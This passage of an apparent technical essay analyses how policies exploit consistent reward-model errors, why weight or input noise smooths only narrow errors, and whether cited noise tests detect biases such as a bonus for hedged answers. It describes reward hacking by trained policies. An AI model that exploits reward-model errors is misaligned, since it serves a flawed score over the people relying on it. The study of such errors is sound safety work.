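An error can also start out random and become consistent. Quantizing a reward model, or adding one draw of Gaussian noise to its weights, changes each response's score unpredictably. But once the weights are fixed, the same response gets the same error every time, and a policy can learn to exploit that error. Drawing new weight noise for every batch would make much of the error average out.

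For images, adding fresh noise to the reward model's input during training has a similar effect, but only on narrow errors. In the earlier example, the score has an extra term 0.01·sin(1000z), where z is the brightness of a pixel. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 multiplies this term by e^(−12.5), which reduces its maximum slope from 10 to about 0.00004. If the reward model also overrates bright images, so that the score rises by 2 for each unit of z, the averaging leaves that slope at 2. Randomized smoothing has the same limitation.

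A noise test can therefore miss the errors that a policy exploits most easily. A reward model that gives every hedged answer a bonus of 0.1 may keep nearly the same bonus when its weights change slightly, and its flip rate could be close to zero. Steep, narrow errors are easier for the test to detect, but they matter mostly when the trainer follows the reward model's gradient, as in Kim and Sim's experiments. PPO and GRPO don't use that gradient. They make high-scoring sampled responses more likely, so a narrow error affects them only if the policy samples a response that benefits from it. Kim and Sim leave testing their method with PPO to future work.

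Zang and colleagues' comparison of ten reward models comes closer to testing the hypothesis for language models. But their rewrites, such as added length or Markdown formatting, can reveal consistent preferences that Gaussian noise would not reveal.
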